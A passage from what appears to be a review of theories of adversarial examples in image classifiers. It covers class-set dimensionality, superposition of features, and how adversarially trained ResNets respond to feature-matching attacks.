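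For ellipsoids that fill the whole space, Salvatore and colleagues estimate a total squared distance of about 50, down from about 500 for low-dimensional ones. A pixel budget of 8 levels allows a squared distance of at most 3. The model therefore explains why high-dimensional classes are closer, but not why they are as close as real adversarial examples show.

They tested the idea on 18 CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench, none designed to reduce these dimensions. More robust networks had lower-dimensional classes, although even the most robust had a participation ratio of about 250. The squared distance from random noise to a class fell from about 600 for the lowest-dimensional classes to nearly zero for the highest. Distances from natural images were slightly shorter and closely tracked those from noise.

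Part of this relationship follows from the sampling method. Each sample starts as random noise, and an optimiser changes it until the network is confident enough. A fragile network needs only a tiny change, so the samples remain almost pure noise, which has a participation ratio of nearly 3,072. A short distance therefore leads almost automatically to a high measured dimension. The two results are better understood as one finding that a slight adjustment to almost any noise makes a fragile network confidently assign it to any chosen class.

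A test on CLIP also suggests that the measure depends little on the concept. Salvatore and colleagues obtained about the same dimension, over 135,000 out of 150,528, for photographs of a bedroom and for a string of meaningless letters.

This account does not require an adversarial example to be off the manifold, so it also allows for errors on the manifold. But it describes the sets that networks learn and does not explain why training produces them, which the manifold argument is meant to do.

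### Superposition

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, Gorton and Lewis (2025) attribute adversarial examples to how networks store information. A layer with 20 units can represent 100 features if each feature is a direction in the layer's activations and only a few are active at once, which is called superposition. The 100 directions cannot all be at right angles, so each feature slightly activates many others. In natural images this interference is small, and the network can learn to filter it out.

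An attacker can make the interference between features add up. Suppose 99 features each overlap with a target feature by 0.2, and the attacker changes each one by 0.05 in the direction that raises the target. The target's activation then rises by 99 × 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.99, although no other feature has changed much. This is the same kind of sum that makes a linear classifier vulnerable, with features in place of pixels.

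Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 units and then reconstruct them. When they made the features sparser, the networks used more superposition and generally became easier to attack, although vulnerability dipped when the features formed opposite pairs. Adversarial training reduced superposition. In the networks they compared in detail, it roughly halved the average interference.

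The evidence from real networks is less direct, because nobody can control or exactly measure superposition in them. Gorton and Lewis trained sparse autoencoders, which approximate activations using a few features at a time, on versions of ResNet-18 with different levels of adversarial training. The autoencoders reconstructed the activations of the more robust networks more accurately. Less superposition would produce this result, but adversarial training might also have made the activations simpler in some other way. The experiment also does not show that superposition makes real networks fragile.

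Superposition is compatible with the idea that attacks move images away from natural data, because faintly activating many unrelated features at once is unusual. But it does not depend on unused directions, since every feature involved can be useful for real images, which fits the findings of Jetley and colleagues. Gorton and Lewis explain the relabelling experiment similarly, proposing that the perturbations contain mixtures of features that the network uses.

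### Adversarially trained networks

Adversarially trained networks are a useful test case because unrestricted feature matching on them made images resemble the guide. Engstrom and colleagues found this in ResNet-50s trained against small l2 perturbations. It held for different starting images, for random noise, and when the guide showed something outside the training classes. Even under a limit too tight for a good match, some of the guide's visible features appeared in the image.

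Each of the explanations is consistent with this result, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between them. In the dimpled manifold model, adversarial training deepens the dimples, so crossing the boundary off the manifold takes a longer step and the gradient points more along the manifold. If non-robust features are responsible, the network no longer relies on them, and an attack has to change features that people can see. Salvatore and colleagues would expect the set of matching images to shrink. Their samples support this, since a few of the lowest-dimensional classes in the most robust networks produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer from random noise. On the superposition account, adversarial training reduces the interference that an attack could exploit.

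Engstrom and colleagues' results narrow the role of architecture. Their ordinary and robust networks were both ResNet-50s, but only in the ordinary ones could an image near the source closely match the target's representation. Both kinds of network give many different images nearly the same representation, but training affects whether one of those images lies within a few brightness levels of an unrelated photograph. The versions of CaffeNet with random weights show that such images can exist without training, but don't show that they persist under every kind of training.

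The manifold account of feature adversaries is plausible but incomplete. It explains how an image of a car can acquire a dog's representation without looking like a dog, since the perturbation can use directions in which natural images do not vary. However, the theorem for flat data covers only one output, and a perturbation along its single shared direction could not move thousands of activations towards those of an arbitrary guide image. The measurements of perpendicular perturbations also come from label attacks rather than feature adversaries.

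A more direct test would be to compute feature adversaries on FONTS for both an ordinary network and an adversarially trained one. If the manifold account is right, the perturbations for the adversarially trained network should have a clearly larger share of their length along the manifold than those for the ordinary network.
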